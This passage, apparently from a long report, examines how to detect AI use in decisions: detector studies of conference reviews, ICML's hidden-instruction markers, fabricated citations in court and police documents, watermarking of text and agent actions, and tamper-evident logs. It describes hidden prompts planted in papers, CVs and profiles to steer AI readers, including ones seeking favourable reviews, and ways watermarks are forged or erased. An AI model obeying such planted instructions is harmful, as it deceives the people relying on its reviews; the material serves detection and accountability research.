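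Pangram sells the detector, so it had an interest in a striking number, but it did run a sensible check on reviews from 2022, and the same model labelled no human review as fully AI-generated. Ordinary false positives therefore can't explain much of the 21%. Saha and colleagues object that the figure probably includes reviews that people wrote with AI help. Polishing alone would account for few of the 15,899 flagged reviews. If a third of the roughly 75,000 reviews were polished and Pangram mislabelled 3.1% of those as fully AI-generated, the total would be under 800.

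Reviews that begin as human notes are a bigger problem. When Saha and colleagues had a model expand a reviewer's main points into a full review, Pangram labelled 93% of the results "AI". These reviews express a person's judgment in a model's words, so they are very different from reviews that nobody thought about.

Duarte and colleagues ran their own detector and Pangram's on the reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference. Pangram's classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, compared with 5% for theirs. Their detector misses about a third of AI reviews from models it was not trained on, but correcting for that would only raise the 5% to 7 or 8%. The two detectors agree much more closely that most reviews had some AI involvement. An ICLR author could therefore be fairly confident that AI was used in at least one of several reviews, but much less confident that it had written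 a whole review.

### Two phrases out of 170,000

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried another approach in 2026, using planted markers. A planted marker is a hidden cue in a document that makes a language model leave a recognisable trace in whatever it writes about that document. The person who supplies the document adds the marker, whereas the operator of the AI system builds in a watermark.

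ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of AI. Policy A banned language models, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spellcheckers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper, suggest criticisms or draft the review. Authors could insist on Policy A, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), written by the organisers, reports that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A. Every reviewer whom ICML later penalised had agreed not to use AI.

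For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. They added a hidden instruction to the file telling any language model to include both phrases in its review, then searched the reviews for them. A person checked every match, in case a reviewer had spotted the instruction and was only mentioning it.

The organisers found AI use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A, and deleted those reviews. Of the 506, 51 had used AI in more than half their reviews, so ICML deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool. ICML requires many authors to review other people's papers in return for submitting their own, and it rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each had broken the rule. The organisers' post says all 506 were reviewing in return for a submission, but *Use and Effects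 of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a later study co-written by several of the organisers, links the 497 rejections to 398 reviewers.

Agarwal and colleagues wrote that the method might catch only the most careless reviewers, who give the file to a model and paste the output into the form. A reviewer could find the instruction and work around it, or reword the review afterwards. The model could fail to follow the instruction, although in tests shortly before the deadline most models followed it more than 80% of the time. The technique was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The organisers added that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

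Kim and colleagues report an anonymous survey, taken after the reviewing had finished, in which 22.5% of the Policy A reviewers who responded admitted using a language model. ICML had assigned about 11,000 reviewers to that policy, and the survey excluded those it had caught. If the respondents were typical, nearly 2,900 reviewers broke the rule, including those caught, and the markers exposed only about 18% of them. The true number may be higher, since people who ignored a rule may also ignore a questionnaire about it. The researchers also ran Pangram on a sample of Policy A reviews, and it classified only about half as human-written.

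Under Policy B, 91.5% of respondents said that they had used a model, but the phrases turned up in only 2.9% of the reviews. Most of these reviewers were polishing their own text or asking questions about the paper, which doesn't necessarily put the phrases in the review. Finding both phrases in a review is therefore close to proof that a model processed the paper, but their absence is only weak evidence that the reviewer didn't use AI. By the survey's figures, it lowers the chance that a Policy A reviewer used AI only from about 26% to 22.5%.

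The scores would not have helped detect AI use either. As an experiment, ICML took the papers whose authors allowed AI and randomly moved some of them to Policy A. Those papers scored 3.31 out of 6 on average, and the rest scored 3.32.

### Why random choice protects the innocent

Style detectors may repeatedly flag someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's, and an average error rate hides this unfairness. Human writing also keeps changing, partly because people now read so much AI text, so old reviews are a poor guide to what people will write next year (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*). ICML based its method on this work.

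Their solution is to have the organiser choose the marker at random, without reference to anything the reviewer writes. Suppose the list has $N$ phrases and an honest reviewer happens to use $k$ of them. The reviewer doesn't know which phrase the organiser drew, and every phrase on the list was equally likely. The chance that it is one of the reviewer's $k$ is therefore

$$\frac{k}{N}$$

whatever the reviewer's style, native language or subject. A reviewer who sounds exactly like a chatbot is no more likely to be accused than anyone else who uses the same number of phrases from the list. The organiser can calculate the bound from the reviews themselves, without assuming anything about how people write.

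Drawing two phrases makes an accident far less likely, because the reviewer has to hit both. The chance is then

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If a reviewer uses eight (a number chosen for illustration) of the 170,000 phrases, the chance of a false accusation is about 1 in 516 million. Across all 53,000 or so reviews under Policy A, the chance of at least one false accusation, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate, would be about 1 in 9,700. ICML's calculation, which Kim and colleagues report, came to about 1 in 10,000. The family-wise error rate is the right figure for an organiser about to accuse hundreds of people at once.

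The list has to be long and its phrases rare. When Rao and colleagues tried a list of 1,000 technical terms, almost every review from ICLR 2021 contained at least one of them, and a randomly drawn term appeared in 0.4% of reviews. At that rate, checking about 10,000 human-written reviews would wrongly flag 40. They found no accidental matches with a list of roughly 110,000 made-up citations, each combining a surname and a year.

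The guarantee covers only accidental use of the phrases. It fails if a reviewer learns them and uses them deliberately, or if someone else writes them into the review, so the human check still matters.

### Could an applicant plant a marker?

The mathematics doesn't require the person planting the marker to run a conference. Rao and colleagues also tested grant proposals, and a model asked to review them reproduced the marker up to 89% of the time. Someone may also give a chatbot a job application or an insurance claim.

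Planting an instruction for language models has exposed AI use at least once in recruitment. In September 2025 Cameron Mattis, who worked at the payments company Stripe, shared a recruiter's email that contained a recipe for flan. His LinkedIn profile had a line asking any language model that processed it to include one. No statistical analysis is needed in a case like this, because a recruiter would not include a recipe by coincidence.

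Ruth would probably want something less conspicuous. Suppose she applies to 50 employers and draws a different phrase for each at random from a list of 100,000. If each reply contains five phrases from the list, the chance of an accidental match is 1 in 20,000 for each reply and about 1 in 400 for at least one among all 50. To convince anyone else, she would have to show that she had drawn the phrases at random beforehand, for example by giving a copy of the draw to a solicitor. ICML did not have this difficulty, because it had nothing to gain from accusing its own reviewers.

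A match would prove that a language model had processed her application and that some of its output had reached the letter, but not that the model had rejected her. The recruiter may have read the whole application, decided against her, and then given a chatbot her CV and asked it to write the feedback. The evidence would be stronger if Ruth found the phrase in the internal assessment, which she might obtain with an access request, because the hiring manager might have relied on that document. That would still show at most that AI influenced the decision. A match in either document would, however, disprove an employer's flat denial that it had used AI.

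The method also misses the systems that matter most in hiring. A tool that scores CVs returns only a number, so there is no text to check. If an employer sends every applicant the same email, its wording won't reveal whether a model read their files.

The applicant takes a considerable risk, because many people hide instructions in documents to cheat. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing concealed prompts, some of which asked AI reviewers for favourable comments, a misuse that Rao and colleagues warn about. That October, the New York Times reported that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 10% of the CVs it scanned with AI. An employer whose software finds a concealed instruction in Ruth's CV is unlikely to check whether it was harmless, so she could lose a job she would otherwise have got.

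The legal position is less clear. Hidden text may breach a job site's terms of use. An employer might also argue that it interferes with a computer system without permission, but that argument would be weak if the text only asked for one harmless phrase. The risk is greater in a court claim or benefits application, because a judge or official could see the text as an attempt to tamper with the process.

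The ethics also differ from the ICML case, where the conference ran the process and its reviewers had promised not to use AI. An employer may have made no such promise and may be breaking no rule. A visible request, like the one on Mattis's profile, at least deceives nobody, though a human reader may find it odd. Regulators and researchers are better placed to use the method because they can put markers in test applications, with no real person's job at stake.

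### Invented facts

Mistakes have revealed AI use in several official decisions without any detector or marker. Language models sometimes write fluent references to things that do not exist, which a reader can discover by looking them up.

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. His opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and attributed quotations to them that they did not contain. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. When the state asked what had happened, he called the errors clerical.

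The errors gave the lawyers grounds to suspect AI, but the judges confirmed its use only in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked them whether AI was responsible. Neals replied that an intern had used ChatGPT, against the rules of his chambers. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

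In October 2025 a safety panel in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the following month. The decision affected thousands of supporters and was based partly on a West Midlands Police report, which mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. When MPs asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, whether the force had used AI, he said it had not. In January 2026 he wrote to correct his evidence, because the fictitious match had come from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

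An affected person can check for invented content without software. Ruth can compare every date, employer and qualification in her feedback with her CV, and a claimant can look up every case or regulation cited in a refusal. A wrong detail is weaker evidence of AI use than a reference to a source that doesn't exist. If the feedback discusses Ruth's five years at a firm where she never worked, a model may have made that up, or a recruiter may have opened another candidate's file. But people seldom invent a complete reference, with a plausible author, title and year, to a book that nobody wrote.

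After complaints about AI-written reviews in 2025, ICLR said that it would use detectors only to choose which papers and reviews its senior organisers should examine, and would impose penalties only if they found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. The organisers of the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, relied more on detectors. In 2026 they rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, mostly because of high Pangram scores, and asked authors to show how they had written another 123. Detectors are AI systems, so AI shaped those decisions too, although the authors were told about it.

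Errors in a text and style-based detectors often identify the same writing as AI-generated. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports 58 accusations that a particular review was AI-generated, found in a search of about 160,000 comments by ICLR authors. The detector Pangram had flagged 50 of the 58 reviews as fully AI-written. The accusations against those 50 often cited concrete evidence such as invented citations, and one reviewer admitted using ChatGPT. The other eight accusations rested only on vague suspicions. The agreement may be partly circular, because Pangram had published its results for every review and some authors could have checked them before complaining.

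Finding no errors is much weaker evidence of whether AI was used. If Wingate's clerk had checked each name and quotation against the record before the order went out, AI would have played the same part in drafting it, but the state's lawyers would have had no reason to ask.

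## Can a decision carry a watermark or a verifiable record?

The person who submits a document can plant a marker in it, but a watermark comes from the operator of the AI system, who builds a statistical signal into its output. Anyone who holds the secret key can test for that signal. According to *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026), Google has used a text watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini models and evaluated it on nearly 20 million responses. If hiring tools marked their decisions this way, somebody with the key could tell Ruth whether one of them had rejected her. But a yes or a no has far less room for a signal than a page of text.

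### How a watermark works in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and several tokens would usually fit. The best-known watermark uses the secret key and the preceding token to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list (Ajith, Singh and Pruthi, 2023, *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*). The model then makes every green token slightly more likely to be chosen. The lists change from one token to the next, so readers don't notice the model favouring particular words.

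The verifier uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, a text of $T$ tokens written without the key should contain about $\gamma T$ of them. For an actual count of $G$, the test score is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

which measures the surplus in standard deviations. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token letter contains 130 green tokens. The expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7, so the score is 4.2. Someone writing without the key would get that many green tokens less than once in 50,000 letters.

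Other watermarks don't change the probabilities. The model normally uses random numbers to pick each token from the likely candidates, and these schemes replace the random numbers with ones computed from the key. The text reads as it would without the watermark, but the verifier can check whether the token choices match the key.

Under either method, the key can influence the output only where more than one token is plausible. *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2025) points out that an almost certain token cannot carry a watermark. Watermarking works well on long texts because they contain many uncertain tokens.

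### How much room a yes or no has

Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable an outcome is. For a decision that comes out one way with probability $p$, it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A yes-or-no decision that is equally likely to go either way has one bit of entropy, the maximum for two outcomes. If the system is 80% certain of the outcome, the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. At 95% it is 0.29, and at 99% it is 0.08. By comparison, 300 words of feedback would have 300 bits even at one bit per word.

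The probability in the formula is the system's own, not Ruth's. She may think her chances are even, but a scoring model that always gives the same file the same score has no entropy. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* that a watermark in a system's choices can carry no more information than the entropy of those choices, and none if the choices are deterministic. Many hiring tools are deterministic, including the pymetrics models that scored applicants' games. *Learning to Watermark* (2025) trained a network to choose which tokens to mark, and it learned to skip tokens with an entropy below 1, which would rule out practically every yes-or-no decision.

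Suppose, though, that a hiring system's decision is certain for 90% of applications, and that it is equally likely to accept or reject each of the other 10%. For each application number, the key generates a target of "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The certain decisions match their targets half the time by chance. If the key settles all the uncertain decisions, those always match. The overall match rate is then 90% × 50% + 10% × 100% = 55%, compared with 50% for an unmarked system.

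Over $n$ decisions, the expected surplus of matches is $0.05n$ and the standard deviation is $0.5\sqrt{n}$, which gives an expected score of

$$z = \frac{0.05n}{0.5\sqrt{n}} = 0.1\sqrt{n}$$

With 900 decisions, the score averages 3, a common threshold for a convincing signal, so about half of all samples of that size would fall short by chance. A verifier who wants a 90% chance of reaching the threshold needs about 1,830 decisions.

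A weaker watermark takes far more decisions to detect. If the key only tilts the coin-flips, so that 60% of them match, the overall match rate is 51%, the expected score is $0.02\sqrt{n}$, and the verifier needs about 22,500 decisions. With the key and a year's 10,000 outcomes from the company that rejected Ruth, a regulator could easily find the stronger watermark, which would score about 10. Finding the weaker one would take more than two years of outcomes.

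Ruth has only one decision to check. If she had thought it 50% likely that the company used a system with the stronger watermark, a match with the watermark's target would raise her estimate to 52%, and a mismatch would lower it to 47%. A single applicant therefore cannot check her own case this way, even with the key.

### Counting only the coin-flips

A verifier can detect a watermark more reliably by ignoring the decisions that the system was sure about. Researchers learned this from computer code, where the rules of the language dictate many of the tokens. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) leaves low-entropy tokens, the ones the model was sure about, out of its count, and *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) gives them less weight. Both methods are more reliable than a plain count.

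A verifier who knows which cases were coin-flips would need far fewer decisions. If the key settles every coin-flip, ten matches in a row would happen by luck only once in 1,024 tries, and ten coin-flips take about 100 decisions to collect, instead of 900. With the 60% tilt, the verifier needs 225 coin-flips, or about 2,250 decisions instead of 22,500. *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. If the average entropy per output is $h$, the number of outputs needed by the best possible test grows roughly as $1/h$, with an extra logarithmic factor, while earlier methods needed $1/h^2$.

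But the verifier needs the list of coin-flips, and only the deployer knows how confident its system was in each case. An employer that compiled the list afterwards could leave out the cases that matched.

Outputs with more possible values have more room for a watermark. Ten equally good applicants can be ranked in about 3.6 million orders, so the ranking can carry almost 22 bits. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026) treats rankings themselves as something to watermark, although its purpose is to protect the ownership of models. A verifier needs the whole list to find a mark in its order, but Ruth sees only her own rejection.

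Identifying one AI system among many takes more evidence than detecting a watermark. According to *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026), the amount of output needed to identify one of $N$ sources is at least $\log N$ divided by the entropy per unit of output. Identifying one source among 1,000 takes about 10 bits. A decision that is 95% certain supplies 0.29 bits, so at least 35 such decisions would be needed under ideal conditions.

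### Marking what AI agents do

Since 2025, researchers have tested watermarks on the actions of AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task by choosing one step after another. The watermarks are meant to let a developer prove that a copied agent is its own, or to trace a bot that is causing trouble. This is the closest existing research to watermarking a decision, because choosing the next action from a short list is much more like deciding than like writing. But the watermarks were not designed to tell people that AI had decided their case.

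*Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025, is the simplest scheme. Huang, Yang and colleagues simulated social media users who could like, bookmark, share, comment on, browse or download a post. In each round, the language model assigns a probability to each action. The scheme uses the key and the round number to select at least three of the six actions and makes those at least 50% more likely. The agent then draws its action from the adjusted probabilities. The verifier counts how often the agent took a selected action.

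The test covered six personalities, such as "active and joyful", with two runs of 50 rounds for each. An unmarked agent should take a favoured action about 25 times in 50. The reported scores correspond to 39 to 42 times for the marked agents and at most 30 for the unmarked ones. No unmarked agent triggered a false alarm, but with only 12 runs the actual false positive rate could still be above 20%.

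The result has not held up well elsewhere. An and colleagues ran Agent Guide with three small open models in three simulated environments, and it never reached a score of 2, the threshold its inventors used. However, An and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their models and settings differed from the original ones.

Agent Guide also requires every action to keep its original position in the log. If one action is missing, the verifier compares each later action with the wrong round's favourites, and the rest of the record looks random. If 10 of 100 actions are missing at random, on average only about eight come before the first gap and are compared with the right round.

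#### Leaving the odds unchanged

Agent Guide changes how the agent behaves. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark designed to leave every action exactly as likely as it would be without one. The method sorts the actions by probability and splits the probabilities into groups within which every action is equally likely. The key picks a group, and the hidden message picks an action inside it.

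If a hiring system is 95% sure it should reject someone, the method would split the probabilities into two groups. One contains only "reject" and the other contains both outcomes equally. The key would pick the first group 90% of the time, leaving no choice to mark. The other 10% of the time it would pick the second group, and the message would determine the outcome. The applicant's overall chance of rejection would still be 90% plus half of 10%, or 95%. A decision that is 95% certain is therefore equivalent to the mixture of settled cases and coin-flips in the sums above, and this method would get an average of 0.1 bits from each one. An eight-bit code, enough to tell 256 owners apart, would take about 80 such decisions.

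Agents have more to choose from. AgentMark hid about 1.2 bits per step in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent has to find and move objects, and about 0.5 bits per step in ToolBench, where the agent chooses among software tools. The agent completed 89.3% of the standard household tasks with AgentMark, 89.5% without a watermark and 78.8% with a scheme that skews the probabilities of its choices.

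The promise covers only the probabilities that the model writes down when asked, which may differ from how it would have acted unprompted. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AgentMark for their own paper, *LoRo-Mark*. The agent using AgentMark fulfilled 50 to 59 requests in each batch of 100, compared with 60 to 71 for an unmarked agent. With so few tasks, some of the gap may be due to chance.

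AgentMark copes well with missing logs because it spreads its message across the steps, so the verifier can recover the message from any surviving steps that hold enough bits in total. Each spare bit beyond that minimum roughly halves the chance of failure. Spare bits also prevent false alarms. In simulations with a 128-bit message, a log with no watermark passed the test about 61% of the time with no spare bits, 0.4% of the time with eight, and never in 1,000 trials with 14.

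It works much less well when the record changes, because the verifier needs the exact wording of what the agent saw at each step. When the researchers reworded those observations without changing their meaning, as might happen if someone had to reconstruct a lost log, the verifier recovered only 17% of the marked bits. Ji and colleagues checked the code and found that the test had used the same key for the original and reworded versions. In real use the key depends on the wording, so rewording could reduce recovery further.

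#### Following the sequence

SeqWM, the method of An and colleagues, ties the key to the agent's last three actions instead of the round number. For each sequence of three, the key picks eight overlapping sets of favoured next actions, and an action becomes more likely the more sets it belongs to. The verifier scores every run of four consecutive actions in the log and compares the total with the totals that 1,000 wrong keys give for the same log. The comparison matters because an agent's actions depend on each other, which makes the ordinary formula for the score overstate the evidence for a watermark.

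The researchers tested SeqWM with three small models on ALFWorld, ToolBench and OASIS, a simulated social network. The watermark was detectable in all nine combinations. In eight, none of the 1,000 wrong keys scored as high as the real one, and in the ninth about 1% did. A missing action spoils at most four of the runs that the verifier checks, so detection stayed near perfect when a few actions were missing and weakened gradually as more were lost.

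Renaming the actions does far more harm, because the method depends on their exact names. Ji and colleagues tested a scheme like SeqWM on logs grouped into batches of 20 tasks. They detected it in every batch when the names were intact, but in only 5% to 17% after they reworded the tools' names and descriptions. Their own method, which groups actions by meaning, still detected the mark in 49% to 66% of reworded batches. However, it missed the mark in more of the unaltered batches, and grouping cut its capacity by about half.

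Decisions have the advantage here because a company could rarely disguise "accept" or "reject" by renaming it. But they suit SeqWM badly in another way. If a company rejects 99% of applicants, the last three decisions are all rejections about 97% of the time, so the key would favour the same outcome for almost everybody.

#### Marking only the test cases

LoRo-Mark, a method by Zou and colleagues, addresses the case of a company that resells somebody else's agent as its own. The agent behaves normally until the owner sends it a request that looks ordinary but whose details, such as a budget or a date, encode an authentication code that only the owner's key can produce. The agent recognises the code and spells out the owner's name three times through its choice of actions.

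None of 10,000 ordinary requests set off the mark, and the agent's performance on 300 ordinary tasks was identical with and without it. The verifier could read the name from only about the first 35% of the steps. It succeeded 88% of the time after somebody replaced 10% of the actions, but only 34% of the time after somebody replaced 20%. Repeating the name seven times raised the success rate at 20% replacement to 91%, but required 122 steps instead of 52.

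Ruth's rejection would carry no mark under this scheme, because she did not send a special request. A regulator could still use the scheme if vendors built it into their products. The regulator could send an employer test applications that the vendor's tool would recognise. Each yes or no would give one bit, so an eight-bit code repeated three times would take 24 applications. The answers would show that the vendor's tool decides applications at that employer, unless a recruiter overruled the tool or a fixed rule decided the applications before it did.

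#### Forging a mark

A watermark is useful as evidence only if outsiders can't fake it. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated attacker that studied 200 marked logs without the key, then altered 50 unmarked ones to imitate the watermark. The verifier accepted 17 of the forgeries when the key worked like AgentMark's and nine when it worked like SeqWM's. When the key also included a fresh identifier for each session, the verifier accepted one.

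Basing the key's target on a unique case number would fix this for decisions. Copying is harder to stop. Ji and colleagues found that an attacker who joined pieces of genuinely marked behaviour passed their test 62% to 94% of the time, depending on the model.

### Who would cooperate, and who would hold the key?

Only the operator of a system can watermark its decisions. A vendor would have to add the watermark, and the employer would have to leave it switched on. An employer that wants to hide its AI use could erase the signal by deciding the coin-flip cases itself instead of using the key, without making its decisions any worse. Vendors have little reason to offer a feature that exposes their customers, and no rule described so far requires them to watermark a yes-or-no decision.

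Somebody also has to hold the key, and Rahaman and colleagues have to assume that key holders are honest, because anyone with the key can fabricate evidence that points to any owner. If only the company has the key, Ruth has to trust the company's report of the test result. If applicants have it, the company can say that they faked a match. That leaves a regulator or an independent laboratory, which would need a copy of each vendor's key, the outcomes and, for the more efficient tests, the system's probabilities.

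Human review is a harder obstacle. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes how human edits to a text replace marked tokens with ones unrelated to the key. A recruiter who reconsiders the AI's decisions has the same effect, and a conscientious one concentrates on the borderline cases, which are the only ones that carry the mark. If she decides half of these coin-flips herself, the surplus of matches halves and the verifier needs 3,600 decisions instead of 900. If she decides 90% of them, the verifier needs 90,000.

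Suppose a company's 10,000 decisions include 1,000 coin-flips, and its recruiter overrules the tool 200 times, always on a coin-flip. The match rate would drop from 55% to 53%, and the score from 10 to 6. A regulator would still find the watermark and could tell from its strength that most of the borderline outcomes had gone through unchanged, but not whether the recruiter had read those files and agreed.

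### Is it fair to let a key decide?

Among 10,000 applicants, the stronger watermark would let the key decide the outcome for 1,000, and about 500 of them would be rejected. The defence is that the system had no reason to prefer either outcome for these people, so something arbitrary had to decide. A coin toss or the order in which applications arrived would have treated them no better. A method like AgentMark's doesn't change anyone's chances.

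That defence fails for most scoring tools, because they do not already decide at random. Pymetrics, for instance, always applied its cut-off the same way. To watermark its decisions, the vendor of such a tool would have to treat close scores as ties. Some people above the cut-off would then lose places to people below it, to create a signal that they could not check.

Who counts as a tie also depends on how the model's uncertainty is measured. Ji and colleagues measured it in two ways, by asking a model to state its probabilities and by reading them from its internal calculations. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.13, so a case that is 50/50 by one measure may be nearly certain by the other.

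If the target depends on the case number, an employee who knows the key and assigns the numbers could give a friend a favourable number. An American lender would also face a legal problem, because it must give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, and the output of a secret key contains no information about the borrower.

Vendors could also bias decisions by accident. Ajith and colleagues tested text watermarks on models giving one-word answers. When every prompt ends the same way, such as with "Answer:", the watermark's key puts "yes" and "no" on the same lists every time, so it can push every case in the same direction. On average, the models lost 10% to 20% of their advantage over random guessing. For one model answering yes-or-no questions, about 19% of possible keys reduced its accuracy to chance. These were small models from 2022 and 2023, but the mechanism does not depend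 on size. A company that asks a watermarked chatbot whether to interview each of 10,000 people could reject more of them because of the watermark.

### Keeping a record instead

A watermark on a decision has to be hidden in the outcome itself, because nothing else is passed on with it. A deployer willing to add one could more simply keep a decision log, recording which system produced each output, which case it was for, and what a human did with it.

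The record has to be quite detailed to be useful. For each step an agent takes, Rahaman and colleagues' log includes the task, what the agent saw, its options, the probability of each, the option it chose, and a session identifier. A hiring log would similarly need the application, the version of the tool, the score, the threshold, the time somebody opened the file, and the name of whoever made the decision. With that record, the company could quickly answer Ruth.

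From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically (Article 12) and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 26). Older tools have the same exemption as under the other high-risk rules. The act specifies what a log must contain only for certain biometric identification systems. For other high-risk systems, logs must cover events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, which need not include whether a recruiter opened a file.

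The logs also exist mainly for the companies and the authorities. Ruth has no right under the act to read them, although she can use a data access request to get the personal information they hold about her. The six-month minimum for keeping them is short, too. When the Dutch authority began investigating Uber in 2021, it was looking at accounts the company had been suspending since 2018, and most of the evidence would have been gone from logs kept for only six months.

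#### Making the record hard to change

A company that keeps its own log can rewrite it when a complaint arrives. In 1991 the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published a way to detect this. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the file produces a different one. If each new record includes the fingerprint of the one before, nobody can alter an old record without changing every later fingerprint. Once the latest fingerprint is published, for example in a newspaper, a log with an altered record will no longer match it.

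A modern version could give each applicant a receipt. The company combines the fingerprints of the day's decisions in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until only one fingerprint remains, which it publishes or sends to a time-stamping service. With 10,000 decisions, Ruth could check that her record was among them using only her own fingerprint and 14 others, less than half a kilobyte of data. The rejection email could include them in a link.

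If she later obtained the record through an access request or a lawsuit, she could compute its fingerprint and compare it with the earlier one. A match would prove that the record had existed in that form on the day of the decision. If the company had also signed the record digitally, it could not deny having issued it. All this takes very little computing, and most of the work is in connecting the recruitment software, the vendor's tool and the email system so that they write to the same log.

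An entry can have a valid receipt and still be false. If the software writes "reviewed by recruiter" whenever somebody clicks a button, the fingerprint will preserve that claim even if the recruiter reviewed nothing. It also can't preserve an entry that nobody made.

#### Proving which model ran

A company can go further and prove cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular output. It publishes a fingerprint of its model, and for each decision it calculates the score along with a zero-knowledge proof, which is data showing that the fingerprinted model produces that score from the person's file. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model's weights, so the company could not cite trade secrecy to avoid providing one.

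The difficulty is that proofs for large models take a long time to compute. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that proving one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes. Proofs have probably become faster since, but at that speed, proving one run for each of 10,000 applications would keep one machine busy for about 104 days. Proofs for the small scoring models that many hiring tools use take far less time.

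A regulator can often get the same assurance by rerunning the saved model on the saved file, though the company has to show its model to somebody. A scoring model should return the same number. A language model that chooses its words partly at random may not give the same answer unless the company also kept the random numbers. The company can also run the model on a chip that signs a statement of which program it loaded. This adds much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have broken the protection on several such chips.

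| Method | What it can prove | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the decisions | That a marked system influenced a large set of decisions | Hundreds or thousands of outcomes, and some cases settled by a key | Whether it affected any one person |
| Ordinary log | What the company recorded | Storage, and staff who keep to the system | Whether the company changed the log or left things out |
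| Signed and time-stamped log | That the company issued this record by this date | Very little computing, some work on the software | Whether the entry was true when the company made it |
| Rerunning the model | That the saved model gives this output for this file | Keeping every version and input | Whether the output affected the decision |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, without revealing the model | Heavy computing for large models | Whether the output affected the decision |
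| Signed statement from a chip | That a given program ran on that chip | Special hardware and trust in its maker | Whether the output affected the decision |

The last column matters a good deal to Ruth because a company could prove that its model gave her a red rating and still maintain that the recruiter ignored it. Only the log of what the recruiter did can help with that, and mathematics can't guarantee that the log is accurate.

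### Proving that no AI was used

All these methods can show that a particular system ran, but not that it was the only one. An employer could log and sign every step of a simple rule-based filter while the recruiter followed recommendations from a language model on another computer. A missing watermark proves even less, since the employer may use a system that doesn't add one.

To prove that AI played no part in a decision, someone would have to watch everything that could have influenced it. Universities do roughly this in supervised exams, where students leave their phones outside. A regulator could do it for a sample of cases by having recruiters judge files on locked-down computers with an inspector in the room, but not for the 10,000 decisions the company makes in an ordinary year.

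This is hardest on employers that rely on people rather than AI. A company that uses AI can produce a signed log or a proof of what its model did, whereas a company whose recruiters read every CV can show only that they opened the files and how long they took. It can also sign a statement that no AI was involved. Ruth could hold the company responsible if that statement proved false, but the signature would prove only who had made the statement.

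## Does being told help the affected person?

A notice before a decision could help someone prepare, ask for a different process or apply elsewhere, and a notice after a refusal could help them object. Either way, the person has to read the notice, learn something from it and act on it. Researchers have tested the first two steps much more thoroughly than the last.

### Reading a notice and learning from it

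Hardly anyone reads the small print when buying or signing up for something. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen reported in 2014 that only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 people sign up for a fake social network, and 98% missed clauses that included a demand for their first-born child as payment. People are probably no more likely to read a line about AI in an employer's privacy policy.

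People notice a prominent label, but it may add nothing to what they know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw an "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and 97.8% of them remembered it afterwards. A third saw the same label plus the bot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

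Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label, 13.1 points among those who saw one, and only 6.3 points among those who saw both the label and the instructions. The label alone probably made little difference because 98% or 99% of people in every group knew they had been talking to AI. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% falsely remembered one.

Applicants can't see a ranking tool at work, so a label saying only that AI was used could be more informative in that case. But many applicants already suspect AI. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, surveyed 1,421 people who had played a hiring company's assessment games without learning who or what would judge them. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), their average guess was 4.69.

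### Who applies after being told

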